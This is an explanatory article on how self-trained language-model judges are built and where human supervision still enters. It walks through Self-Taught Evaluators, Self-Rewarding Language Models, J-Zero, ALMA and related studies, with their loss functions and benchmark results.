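# Human Supervision That Remains in Self-Trained AI Evaluators

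## How a model trains itself to judge, and where people enter

A judge, or evaluator, is a language model that scores another model's answer or picks the better of two answers. Developers use judges because language models produce open-ended text faster than people can read it, and because a simple program can't check a letter, a summary or a piece of advice against an answer key. Most judges learned their task from people, who read pairs of answers and recorded which one they preferred. A self-trained judge learned mainly from verdicts and comparisons that language models generated, and developers often describe it as needing no human annotation. That description is accurate for one stage of the work, but people still supply the model that training starts from and the requests that the answers respond to, among other things.

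### How developers ordinarily train a judge

During training, a judge model can grade a model's attempts and so steer what that model learns. After training, a judge can stand in for human raters when developers compare the finished model with others. Many public leaderboards rely on a single fixed judge model for this comparison (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024, *Self-Taught Evaluators*).

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which tunes a language model to people's preferences. Lambert (2026) describes it in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, the developer trains a language model to follow requests, usually by supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model example requests with written answers and adjusts its weights to make those answers more likely. Second, people compare answers, and the developer uses their comparisons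 to train a reward model, a judge that outputs a number. Each comparison yields a preference pair, which consists of an instruction (the user's request) and two answers, with a human preference label marking the better one. Third, the developer uses the reward model's number as the signal for training the language model further.

The arithmetic of a reward model is short. Write $r(x, y)$ for the number it gives to answer $y$ to instruction $x$, and suppose that a person preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$. Training then lowers the quantity

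$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)$$

known as the Bradley–Terry loss, where $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's. Only the difference matters, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. The person contributes one bit per pair, and a usable reward model takes thousands of them.

Other judges write out their reasoning and end with a verdict, such as A or B. A developer can train them by supervised fine-tuning on written judgements. A model can generate these judgements itself, and the developer then uses human labels to select the ones that reached the right verdict. Self-training works the same way but replaces the human labels with something else.

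### Why developers want to do without the labels

Money is the plainest reason to reduce human annotation. Lambert describes preference tuning as taking more compute, data and time than supervised fine-tuning, and Wang and colleagues note that coding and mathematics require expert annotators. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) cite more than a million annotations used for one family of models that theirs competed with.

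Preference labels also become outdated. Each one records a person's view of two particular answers from the models available at the time. Once newer models stop making the mistakes that separated the old pairs, those pairs give a judge little training on the distinctions that now matter. Wang and colleagues give this as a reason for generating fresh data. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, make the same point about judges for models that handle images, and add that new kinds of task also make labels outdated.

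Yuan and colleagues conjecture that a reward model trained on human preferences may never exceed human performance. They also observe that developers normally freeze the reward model, so it cannot improve alongside the model it grades. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) provide some experimental support for this second point. When they froze the judge in their system, the model under training improved for about three rounds and then levelled off.

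A developer can also avoid collecting new human labels by copying the verdicts of a stronger commercial model. Lin and colleagues note that this still relies indirectly on human annotation, because the commercial models rely on it. The same can be true of a self-trained judge if someone else tuned its starting model on human preferences.

### The Self-Taught Evaluators loop

Wang and colleagues at Meta published their method in August 2024, and much of the later work on self-trained judges builds on it. Their starting model (the model as it was before self-training) was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. They wanted to make it better at judging pairs of answers without using any new human preference labels.

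The loop begins with a large pool of instructions from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. The researchers had another model, Mixtral, sort the instructions into categories such as coding, brainstorming and creative writing. They kept 20,582 from the reasoning category because they expected them to be hard.

Next, for each instruction $x$, Mixtral wrote an ordinary answer, $y^w$. It then wrote an altered version of the instruction, close in topic but different in meaning, and a good answer to that version, $y^l$. Because $y^l$ was written for a different instruction, it should answer $x$ less well, so the researchers labeled $y^w$ the winner ($w$) and $y^l$ the loser ($l$) without having a person compare them. Two answers form a constructed pair when one is presumed better because of how they were produced.

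The current judge then receives the instruction and both answers, labelled A and B in random order because language models tend to favour one position over the other. The judge produces up to 15 separate judgements, each with reasoning and a final verdict. A program discards every judgement whose verdict disagrees with the presumed label and keeps one of the rest at random. If all 15 disagree, the pair is left out of that round's data.

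In one published example, a user asks for the percentage difference between 16,200 and 12,000, and both answers arrive at 35%. The judging model lists five criteria, scores each answer out of five on each, and chooses A because A uses the term "percentage difference" where B uses "percentage calculation". This is a weak reason, but the program checks only the letter at the end, so a judgement with the expected letter passes whether its reasoning is weak or strong.

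Each surviving judgement $j$ becomes one training example:

$$\big((x,\; y^A,\; y^B),\; j\big)$$

The model reads the part in the inner brackets and the judge prompt, and learns to write $j$. The judge prompt tells the judge what to look for and how to report its verdict. Supervised fine-tuning lowers $-\log p(j \mid x, y^A, y^B)$, the negative log-probability of the judgement given the rest, and leaves the text of the two answers out of the loss. The presumed label determines which machine-written judgements the model learns from, but contributes no reasoning.

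Once the data was complete, the researchers fine-tuned the judge and repeated the process, using the improved judge to write the next set of judgements. Each pass, or round, started training from Llama-3-70B-Instruct again, so an earlier judge influenced a later one only through the judgements it had written. There was no trained judge in the first round, so Mixtral wrote the judgements, and the trained Llama model wrote them from the second round on. "Self-taught" is therefore a slightly loose description, since a different model wrote the answer pairs and the first set of judgements.

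### The result on RewardBench

Wang and colleagues tested the judge mainly on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is marked as better. A judge's accuracy is the percentage of pairs on which it picks that answer, and random guessing would score about 50%. For comparison, they also trained a judge from the same starting model on HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 10,000 human annotations. People had rated the answers in that dataset for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the researchers used a weighted sum of these ratings in place of the presumed label.

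| Round | Constructed pairs only | Human-labelled HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 75.4 | 75.4 |
| 1 | 83.9 | 85.6 |
| 2 | 86.0 | 86.3 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 87.0 |
| 4 | 87.7 | 87.0 |
| 5 | 88.3 | – |

After five rounds of training, a judge with no human preference labels in its own training data scored 88.3, compared with 85.6 for a judge trained for a single round on human labels and 84.3 for a January 2024 version of GPT-4.

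That comparison is uneven, though, because it sets five rounds of training on constructed pairs against one round on human labels. With repeated rounds, the human-labelled version reached 87.0, which narrows the gap to 1.3 points. It was ahead for the first two rounds and fell behind from the third. Nvidia's reward model, which was trained on HelpSteer2 and outputs a score with no written reasoning, scored slightly higher than either at 88.8. Some of the gain also came from using Mixtral. When Llama wrote both the answers and the judgements, the first round reached 81.4, compared with 83.9 with the Mixtral data.

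The gains were also uneven across question types. Accuracy rose from 58.9 to 84.2 on RewardBench's difficult chat pairs and from 69.2 to 91.5 on safety. On reasoning, the category from which the instructions came, it rose only from 78.5 to 81.0, while one round of training on human labels reached 86.7. On MT-Bench, which compares a judge's verdicts with people's, agreement rose from 77.8% to 78.9%. A cautious reading is that, for this starting model and on RewardBench as a whole, constructed labels did roughly as well as ten thousand human annotations.

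### Other self-training pipelines

Four other pipelines show how far the design can vary, above all in where the signal for "better" comes from.

Earlier in 2024, Yuan and colleagues had trained one model, Llama 2 70B, both to answer instructions and to score its own answers out of five. They began with supervised fine-tuning on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 worked examples of judging, which were checked against human rankings. In each round that followed, the model wrote four answers to each new instruction, scored them, and learned from the highest- and lowest-scoring pair through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

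Lin and colleagues applied the Self-Taught Evaluators loop to vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Their model made worse answers by inserting errors into its own descriptions. When a question had a short answer, they instead counted the model's most frequent answer as the better one. Accuracy on the VL-RewardBench benchmark rose from 0.38 to 0.54 over four rounds according to their results table, though they report 0.51 in the abstract.

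*RECURSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes Recursive Self-Evaluation (RecurSE), a system that trains a judge without presumed labels. The judge answers yes or no on each of several stated criteria, and an up-to-date copy of the same model scores the judge's reasoning from 0 to 4 to supply the training reward.

J-Zero trains three models together: a Challenger that writes tasks, a Solver that answers them and a Judge that scores the answers. Chu and colleagues label one answer in each pair as better based on where the answers came from. For example, they count the Solver's answer to a task as better than the Challenger's. They then use these pairs to update the Judge with the Bradley–Terry loss. They describe the system as starting from "zero data", although the Judge begins as Skywork-Reward-V2, a ready-made reward model.

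### Six places where people can enter

People can enter this kind of pipeline at six points, from the model that training starts with to the test that measures the result.

1. The starting model and any example judgements. A starting model usually arrives with a history of supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, much of it on material that people wrote or rated. Some developers add example judgements on top, as Yuan and colleagues did.

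2. The instructions. People typed the WildChat requests for purposes of their own, and the judge practises on whatever they happened to ask. In J-Zero a model writes the tasks, but it does so from a prompt in which the researchers listed the kinds of task they wanted.

3. The labelling rule. This is the procedure that decides, without asking a person about each case, which answer counts as better. A program can apply it to twenty thousand pairs, but Wang and colleagues had to decide beforehand that an answer to an altered instruction is a worse answer to the original.

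4. The judge prompt and verdict format. The prompt states the criteria, or rubric: the qualities against which the judge is to assess an answer. Wang and colleagues used one that lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It also fixes the form of the verdict, A or B, and so leaves no room for a tie.

5. The selection set. Developers use this labelled data to choose a prompt, to choose among saved versions of the model or to decide when to stop, without training on it. Liu and colleagues keep 100 human-verified prompts for the purpose.

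6. The final scoring. Somebody has to establish that the judge is any good, and that normally means comparing its verdicts with people's. One of the tests that Liu and colleagues use takes the majority vote of physicians as the right answer.

A selection set and a final benchmark don't directly change the judge's weights, but they still affect which judge results when a developer keeps the version that agrees best with the human labels in them. An input's anchoring is how firmly it fixes the judge's verdicts. Developers can measure it by removing or changing the input and seeing how much the verdicts change. A judge with many human inputs may still be weakly anchored, since it might turn out much the same with half of them removed.

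### No preference labels, or no human input

Wang and colleagues' central claim is that their method uses "no human annotated preferences in the training loop". This claim covers only one kind of data at one stage of the work, and it is true by their account of the main experiment. They list human-written instructions among their assumptions, and they acknowledge as a limitation that the method needs a capable starting model "already reasonably aligned" to human preferences.

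None of the five pipelines meets the much stronger standard of "no human input". Lin and colleagues use the phrase "without human annotations" in their title, but specify in the text that they mean preference annotations; their images and questions came from an existing public dataset. Chu and colleagues conclude that their Judge keeps pace "without external data or human feedback", which describes the updates inside the loop but not the reward model that the Judge started as. Liu and colleagues are the most precise about what they removed. They take human labels out of the training reward and say that they keep some for deciding when to stop.

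A reader can check the narrow claim against a description of the training data. Checking the broad claim would also require tracing where the starting model, instructions, prompts and selection labels came from, and developers of large models seldom publish everything they trained on.

Which claim matters depends on why a developer wants to avoid labels. The narrow claim is enough for a developer who wants to save on annotators or to refresh a judge when new models appear. It is not enough for one who hopes to build a judge that can exceed human performance, because a judge can inherit people's preferences through its starting model even when its training uses no new labels.

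## What supervised training gives the judge before self-training starts

All the self-trained judges described so far started from a model that had already been trained. That model's behaviour may come from millions of annotations that the judge's developers never saw. Some developers also add thousands of example judgements, which are worked evaluations collected only to teach the judging task.

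### What a tuned model already knows about judging

A base model has learned only to predict the next piece of text, so it makes a poor judge. Given an instruction and two answers, it may write a third answer or continue the text in some other plausible way. Instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on requests and written answers, teaches the model to treat its input as a request and to reply in the form requested. Because a judge prompt is also a request, a tuned model can compare two answers and give a verdict even if nobody has trained it to judge.

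Preference training then pushes the model towards the kinds of answer that people chose. DPO, the method that trains directly on preference pairs, lowers the quantity

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model under training gives to answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it gave before this stage, and $\beta$ is a constant that controls how far the model may drift. The expression has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss, with $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of the score $r$. DPO therefore fits a reward model inside the language model's probabilities, hence the subtitle of the 2023 paper that introduced it, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. A written verdict such as "A"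 isn't a direct reading of that hidden score, so a preference-tuned model can still judge badly. But if the preference pairs came from people, later self-training starts from weights that human comparisons have already shaped.

*ALMA* (Yasunaga, Shamis et al., 2024) tested how well a model judges without supervised tuning. Llama 3 8B Base, given three examples in the prompt and asked to score answers from 0 to 10, picked the better answer in 49.2% of RewardBench pairs, about as often as guessing would. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the starting model for Self-Taught Evaluators, reached 75.4% on the same benchmark before any self-training. The 70B model is also almost nine times as large and compared the answers side by side, so tuning is not the only difference between the two. Still, *ALMA* puts the number of human annotations used to tune Llama 3 Instruct in the millions.

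The 70B starting model scored 75.4% on RewardBench, and the finished judge scored 88.3%. If guessing scores 50%, the starting model already had about two thirds of the finished judge's advantage over chance. On the benchmark's ordinary chat pairs, accuracy fell slightly over five rounds of self-training, from 97.6% to 96.6%.

The choice of starting model can matter about as much as a round of self-training. Wang and colleagues report a score of 82.2% for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a later release of the same size, with no self-training. That is 6.8 points above the model they started from, while their first round of self-training added 8.5 points and all five rounds added 12.9. The two releases may differ in many ways besides their preference data, so the 6.8 points don't measure the value of human labels. But the gap does mean that a developer could raise a judge's score substantially by swapping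 the starting model, without adding any labels to the training loop.

### What Self-Taught Evaluators needs from its starting model

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a starting model already reasonably aligned with human preferences, because that model has to write the first judgements before any judge training. They tested only large models and leave open whether a smaller one would work.

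The filter in their loop cannot make up for a weak starting model. It keeps a pair if at least one of 15 judgements reaches the expected verdict. If the judge tossed a coin each time, the chance that all 15 verdicts would be wrong is $(1/2)^{15}$, or about 0.00003, so the filter would be expected to discard fewer than one of the 20,582 pairs. The training data would then pair expected verdicts with unrelated reasoning. Because the filter selects only for verdicts, any sound reasoning has to come from the model that writes the judgements.

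In the first round that model was Mixtral, an outside model that was itself instruction-tuned. Wang and colleagues compared three ways of dividing the work, training Llama-3-70B-Instruct for one round on the data from each.

| Answers from | Judgements from | RewardBench overall | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | Mixtral | 83.9 | 85.7 | 82.6 |
| Llama 3 | Llama 3 | 81.4 | 85.0 | 77.5 |
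| Mixtral | Llama 3 | 80.0 | 72.8 | 79.4 |

With Mixtral's answers held fixed, using Mixtral's judgements instead of Llama's raised the overall score by 3.9 points. Most of the difference came from safety, where the gap was 12.9 points. Llama's judgements did much better on safety when Llama had also written the answers, so the choice of answer writer and the choice of judgement writer interact. Separating their effects would require the missing fourth combination, Llama's answers with Mixtral's judgements. Even so, the best first-round judge combined the supervised training of two models, and the judge that took over writing judgements had learned from Mixtral's judgements.

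### The ready-made judge in J-Zero

"Zero data" fairly describes what the loop adds to two of J-Zero's three models, the task-writer and the answerer. Both start as Qwen3 base models and train on tasks that the system writes for itself.

The judge begins as Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a finished reward model with 8 billion parameters. Chu and colleagues credit it to a 2026 paper whose subtitle, *Scaling Preference Data Curation via Human-AI Synergy*, indicates that people and AI systems worked together on the model's preference data. Human preferences therefore entered J-Zero before its first iteration, through the judge, whose scores train the other two components. In describing their experiments, Chu and colleagues don't report how many human judgements went into the model, so readers can't tell from the label "zero data" how large this input was.

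RM-Bench tests whether reward models can identify the better of two answers when it is sometimes presented more elaborately than the worse one and sometimes more plainly. The judge began as the Skywork model, which scored 92.61 at iteration 0, and it scored 93.95 after training alongside the other two models. The loop added 1.34 points to a judge that was already 42.61 points above guessing.

Accuracy changed more on difficult pairs, where the better answer was the plainer one, than it did on average. It rose from 85.08 to 89.85 on these pairs, which removed about a third of the errors. It fell slightly, from 97.40 to 96.66, on pairs where the better answer was the more elaborate one. Accuracy rose 3.70 points on chat and 1.24 on mathematics, and barely changed on safety, where it started at 98.69. Self-training seems to have reduced the ready-made judge's existing preference for polished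 answers.

The judge also received little training. Each iteration gave it 8 training steps of 64 pairs, or about 5,120 pairs over ten iterations. Chu and colleagues say they wanted to keep the judge suited to the latest answers, not to raise its score on a fixed benchmark. RM-Bench may therefore understate how much the updates helped the rest of the system, but it does show that the judge had most of its general ability at the start.

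Chu and colleagues also ran J-Zero with a 3-billion-parameter judge, but it came from the same Skywork family. They did not test a judge without prior preference training. One direction they suggest is a judge that writes out its assessments, which would let a single base model fill all three roles. That design would remove the ready-made reward model, and with it the largest human input to the judge.

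### Example judgements in Self-Rewarding Language Models

Few developers can retrain a large model without its original human data, so the effect of that data is hard to study. The effect of example judgements is easier to study, because a developer can train a model with and without them. Yuan and colleagues did this with Llama 2 70B, a base model, and recorded how much each stage of training contributed.

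The human data came from Open Assistant, a public dataset in which people wrote answers to one another's requests and ranked them. The researchers fine-tuned the base model on 3,200 opening exchanges in English, using only the answers that people had ranked highest. The resulting model could follow instructions but had not been trained on any examples of judging.

Open Assistant held human rankings of answers but no written evaluations, so the researchers had the newly tuned model write them. The model read an instruction and an answer, wrote a short justification and then gave a score out of five. The researchers kept an evaluation only if the resulting order of scores agreed with the human ranking. Many answers had received a 4, so they also discarded some evaluations with that score. This left 1,630 evaluations for training and 541 for testing. Self-Taught Evaluators later used a similar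 filter, but with a presumed label in place of the human ranking.

The researchers then compared each version of the judge with the human rankings in the test examples. The share of answer pairs that the judge put in the same order as people did was 65.1% after the instruction examples alone and 78.7% once the example judgements were added. One round of self-training brought it to 80.4%, and another to 81.7%. The total gain was

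$$81.7 - 65.1 = 16.6 \text{ points}$$

of which $78.7 - 65.1 = 13.6$ points, or about 82%, came with the example judgements. Self-training supplied the other 3.0 points.

That 82% applies to one measure. Yuan and colleagues reported four others, and the split varies widely among them.

| Agreement with human rankings | Instruction examples only | With example judgements | After two rounds of self-training | Share of gain from example judgements |
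|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the same order | 65.1% | 78.7% | 81.7% | 82% |
| Whole ranking identical | 10.1% | 13.1% | 14.3% | 71% |
| Answers scored 5 that people ranked top | 39.6% | 41.5% | 43.2% | 53% |
| Spearman correlation | 0.253 | 0.279 | 0.349 | 27% |
| Kendall correlation | 0.233 | 0.253 | 0.324 | 22% |

Spearman and Kendall correlations measure how closely two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. On both measures, most of the improvement came from self-training. Ties in the judge's scores may be part of the reason. The test instructions have fewer than three ranked answers on average, so a judge that orders four pairs in five correctly should reproduce the whole ranking far more often than one time in seven. Frequent ties would explain the discrepancy, and measures can differ in how they treat ties. Yuan and colleagues don't specify how they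 counted them.

There are other reasons not to quote the 82% as a general figure. It comes from one model, and the test examples came from the same dataset as the example judgements, so the same community of volunteers set the standard for both. The test is also small. If it provided about 541 independent comparisons, the standard error on an accuracy near 80% would be about 1.7 points, as large as the gain from either round of self-training. The 13.6-point rise is much larger than that.

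The 65.1% baseline comes from a model that had already learned from 3,200 human-written answers, so the calculation doesn't count their effect as human input. The baseline also depends on the judge prompt, since the same model reached only 26.6% with a different one. Still, the experiment shows that the example judgements produced a large, immediate rise in how often the judge ranked two answers in the same order as people had.

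### What happened without the example judgements

Yuan and colleagues also ran their whole loop on a model trained only on the instruction examples, without example judgements. This model often failed to give a score in the required form. When it did give one, the score was typically 4, and the researchers had to discard pairs with equal scores because the loop can learn only from answers with different scores.

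From the same number of new instructions, the loop without example judgements produced 541 usable pairs for the first round of self-training and 429 for the second, while the full method produced 3,964 and 6,942. In the second round, the loop without example judgements therefore had about 6% as much training data as the full method. (The match between the 541 pairs and the 541 test examples is a coincidence.)

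Yuan and colleagues describe the example judgements as not strictly necessary, because a model tuned on instruction examples alone can already act as a judge. A model that started this way did improve, but it lagged far behind the full method, and the gap widened in the later round. The experiment doesn't show whether the full method won because its judge was better or because it produced many more pairs to learn from. Much of the benefit of the example judgements could have come from teaching the model to fill in a score properly and use the whole scale, rather than from teaching it what people like.

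Training on example judgements did not make the model noticeably worse at answering. In a direct comparison, the version trained with them won 30.5% of the time, the version trained without them won 30.9%, and the rest were ties. The model's answers improved later, when it was trained on pairs that the judge selected.

### Smaller and more indirect seed sets

ALMA repeats this design with a newer base model and shows what the judge gained from each step. Yasunaga and colleagues used 5,000 instruction examples from an open dataset and 4,000 example judgements they commissioned. For each of 2,000 requests, Llama models wrote two answers, and annotators scored each answer from 0 (unusable) to 10 (outstanding). The researchers chose this scale because they found that a 1-to-5 scale didn't separate answers finely enough.

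They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Base on the 4,000 scores and then made two changes that required no more annotation. In place of the single whole number that the judge would have written, they took the probability $p(k)$ that it assigned to each score $k$ and computed the average

$$s = \sum_{k=0}^{10} k\,p(k)$$

so that two answers which would both have received a 9 could now receive, say, 9.21 and 8.87. They then had the judge score 20,000 machine-generated examples and trained it further on its own scores, a step they call self-distillation.

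| Judge | RewardBench accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model with three examples in the prompt | 49.2% | – |
| Fine-tuned on 4,000 human-scored answers | 66.9% | 17.7 |
| The same judge with averaged scores | 84.6% | 17.7 |
| The same judge after self-distillation | 86.3% | 1.7 |

Self-distillation, the only step in which the judge learned from its own verdicts, accounted for less than 5% of the total gain. That gain came entirely from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 88.9% to 92.4%. Accuracy on both kinds of chat question dropped by about one percentage point.

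Using averaged scores improved accuracy as much as the human labels did, so it is hard to credit the labels alone. On the difficult chat pairs, accuracy rose from 35.7% to 55.0% when the researchers changed only how they read the model's scores. Guessing would get half of those pairs right, so the lower figure probably reflects ties counted as failures. The fine-tuned judge seems to have been better at telling answers apart than its whole-number scores showed. Yasunaga and colleagues didn't report averaged scores for the untuned base model, so it is unclear how much of this ability came from the 4,000 labels.

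Yasunaga and colleagues favour the view that the base model already has the knowledge and that a small seed set brings it out. Their final model's results partly support this. GPT-4o, as an outside judge, gave its answers an average of 8.22 out of 10, against 8.25 for Llama 3 8B Instruct, which was trained with far more human annotation. But most of the improvement came early, when tuning on the 5,000 instruction examples raised the base model's score from 4.00 to 7.94. Ten further rounds of training on machine-generated data added 0.28 points. They also conclude that high-quality seed data remains essential and that human input cannot be removed entirely.

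Example judgements can also come from other models, with human labels used at an earlier stage. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapted self-rewarding to mathematics by having the judge compare individual steps of a solution. No dataset of such comparisons existed, so they built one. They trained a 72-billion-parameter model on PRM800K, a dataset in which human raters had marked individual steps of mathematical solutions. They used this model to find pairs of better and worse steps, then asked OpenAI's o1 to judge each pair and explain its verdict. They kept a judgement only if it agreed with the model trained on PRM800K and stayed the same when they swapped the order of the two steps.

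Zhang and colleagues obtained 4,679 example judgements this way and set 500 of them aside for testing. No person had ranked any of those pairs, but human verdicts on other steps had trained the model that decided which judgements to keep. The examples also indirectly reflected any human feedback used to train o1. Zhang and colleagues added 28,889 worked solutions as instruction examples.

In Zhang and colleagues' results on six mathematics benchmarks, most of the gain came from the seed data, as with ALMA's answers, though self-training contributed a larger share than in ALMA. With a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy rose from 36.1% to 51.3% after training on the seed data and to 55.7% after three rounds of self-training. With a 72-billion-parameter model, it rose from 48.6% to 55.9% and then to 60.6%. The seed data therefore accounted for about 78% of the smaller model's gain and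 61% of the larger model's. These figures measure how well the models solve problems, and the worked solutions in the seed data must have contributed much of the early rise, so the figures are weak evidence of what the example judgements contributed. Zhang and colleagues attribute their method's advantage over ordinary self-rewarding to more precise feedback on each step.

### When ten thousand labels made little difference

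The experiments with Self-Taught Evaluators suggest the opposite. Wang and colleagues compared HelpSteer2, the dataset of about 10,000 human annotations, with constructed pairs, and also tried it in two other roles.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the starting model on the labelled HelpSteer2 data, then had it write the judgements for the constructed pairs. This is close to adding example judgements at the start of the loop. After one round, the judge scored 87.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.9 for the version that began without labels. After two rounds, the scores were 86.6 and 86.0. The unlabelled version reached 88.3 after five rounds, but they reported only two rounds for the labelled version, so the results don't show whether more rounds would have improved it. They conclude that starting with labelled data doesn't clearly outperform training on unlabelled data alone.

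The labels hardly changed the overall score, but they did affect scores on particular kinds of question. On reasoning, the judge with the labelled start scored 85.8 after two rounds, while the unlabelled judge scored only 81.0 even after five. On difficult chat pairs, the unlabelled judge finished with the higher score, 84.2 to 77.4.

In the other experiment, Wang and colleagues mixed constructed pairs and HelpSteer2 labels in a single training set and ran one round. Constructed pairs alone scored 83.5 and labels alone scored 85.6. The mixtures scored between 83.3 (two parts constructed data to one part labels) and 85.8 (five parts to one), with no consistent trend. The best mixture beat the labels alone by 0.2 points, which is too small a difference to interpret, since a single finished judge's score varied between 88.3 and 88.9 when they shuffled the order of the answers in the test.

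### When sixteen labels made a large difference

*Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues, 2026) shows that a handful of labels can still help a very capable model. The paper studies judges that grade how relevant a document is to a search query. Unlike self-trained judges, these are not trained at all. For each query, which the paper calls a topic, Claude Opus 5.5 reads the official grading guidelines and writes three short Python programs, which then grade every document without further calls to a language model.

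The researchers compared the grades with those of trained assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means full agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Adding 16 human-graded passages on the topic to the model's prompt raised alpha by between 0.096 and 0.166 on three collections of web search queries from 2019 to 2021. On the 2020 collection, it rose from 0.483 to 0.649. More than half of the gain came from the first four labels, one for each grade on the scale. On Robust04, a collection of longer documents in which relevant ones are rare, the gain was only about 0.03.

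Agichtein and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for why so few labels have such a large effect. The guidelines define the grades in general, but don't specify where the assessors drew the lines between them on a given topic. One graded passage at each level shows where those lines are. The three passages that best match a query's keywords tend not to cover all the grades. Consistent with the explanation, labelling those three changed alpha by at most 0.031, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

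Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about labels in general. The researchers had to know the grades beforehand to pick passages from every grade. An ordinary developer would not know them, so the gains show what well-chosen labels could achieve. The version "without labels" was also given graded passages from three other topics, along with the usual proportion of each grade. The experiment therefore measures how much the 16 labels from this topic add to knowledge of similar topics.

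Agreement with the assessors also depended on which model wrote the programs. It fell significantly, both with and without the topic labels, when Agichtein and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 5.5 with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model. A conventional classifier trained on the same 16 labels agreed less with the assessors than the programs did, scoring 0.543 on the 2020 collection. The labels were most useful to a model that could already do the task and only needed to adjust its standard.

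### Why labels matter so much in some studies and so little in others

These findings are compatible because the models had different training before they received the labels. Yuan and colleagues and Yasunaga and colleagues began with base models. Their example judgements had to teach the task itself, including how to produce a usable score, and a few thousand were enough for a large gain. Wang and colleagues began with a model that had already been trained on a great deal of human feedback and could judge at 75.4%. Another 10,000 annotations largely repeated what it had learned, and the constructed pairs also gave it useful practice. The small effect of HelpSteer2 is therefore weak evidence that human labels are dispensable, since Meta may already have paid for most of them when it trained the starting model.

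How closely the labels match the test also matters. In the Open Assistant and search experiments, the labels came from the same source as the test, and in the search experiment they also covered the same topic. A judge trained on such labels learns about the standard it will be tested against. HelpSteer2 contains one group's ratings for helpfulness and several other qualities, while RewardBench combines pairs from different kinds of task. A judge could learn HelpSteer2's standard perfectly and gain little on RewardBench. This mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because ALMA's labels also came from a different source than RewardBench and still accompanied a rise of 17.7 points. But ALMA's base model was at chance, so almost any training in how to judge would have helped it.

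Timing may explain some of the remaining disagreement. In Self-Taught Evaluators, the judge with a labelled start was 3.1 points ahead after one round and 0.6 points ahead after two. If labels mainly let a judge reach a given level sooner, they will look valuable in a study that stops early but not in one that runs for five rounds. This is a conjecture, because it rests on only two labelled-start rounds.

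A direct test would give the same labels to the base and the tuned version of one model, run both for several rounds, and score them against raters who had no part in the training data. None of these studies did that. Yasunaga and colleagues leave to future work the closely related question of which human annotations are indispensable and which a model could produce itself.

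## The human-written instructions the judge practises on

Every comparison in a judge's training data starts with an instruction, which limits how the two answers can usefully differ. Answers to an arithmetic question can differ in whether the sum is right, but they give a judge no practice at noticing tact, which can distinguish replies to someone who wants to comfort a grieving friend. Whoever chooses the instructions therefore chooses which distinctions the judge practises, even if nobody labels the answers.

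The training loss shows the same thing. Suppose that the instructions fall into categories, such as coding or advice, and that category $c$ makes up a share $w_c$ of the training data. The average loss is then

$$L(\theta) = \sum_c w_c\, L_c(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the judge's weights and $L_c$ for its average loss on category $c$. A category with a share of zero adds nothing to the sum, so the judge improves there only if something it learned elsewhere carries over. Developers set these shares when they pick a source of instructions and decide what to filter out.

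### How Self-Taught Evaluators chose its instructions

Of the WildChat requests that Mixtral sorted, Wang and colleagues kept only the 20,582 in what they call the reasoning category. Their sorting prompt listed 15 categories, among them summarisation and asking for advice. A model did the sorting, but the researchers wrote the list and decided which part of it to use. (The list has entries for both "Mathematical reasoning" and "Knowledge and Reasoning", and they don't specify which they mean.)

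This choice changed what the judge practised on. The researchers had Llama-3-70B-Instruct describe the selected requests and all of WildChat. The selected set contained more complex requests about logic and science, while WildChat as a whole had a greater share about relationships and entertainment. WildChat also had a cluster of very long requests, such as transcripts and long coding tasks, that the selected set lacked.

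### What happened when the instructions changed

Wang and colleagues also trained judges on three other sources and compared them on RewardBench. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the starting model.

| Training source | Overall | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (hh-rlhf) | +4.2 | −0.4 | −3.5 | +17.8 | +0.3 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | +3.9 | −1.5 | −0.1 | +10.2 | +4.5 |
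| Coding (WildChat) | +4.0 | −1.0 | −3.0 | +16.1 | +1.2 |
| Reasoning (WildChat) | +8.1 | −0.1 | +11.7 | +15.0 | +3.1 |

The paper concludes that a source generally improves the categories related to it. The safety data produced the largest gain on safety, and the mathematics data produced the largest on reasoning. But all four sources raised safety accuracy by at least 10 points, and coding requests came within 2 points of the safety data, so much of that gain must come from practice at judging in general.

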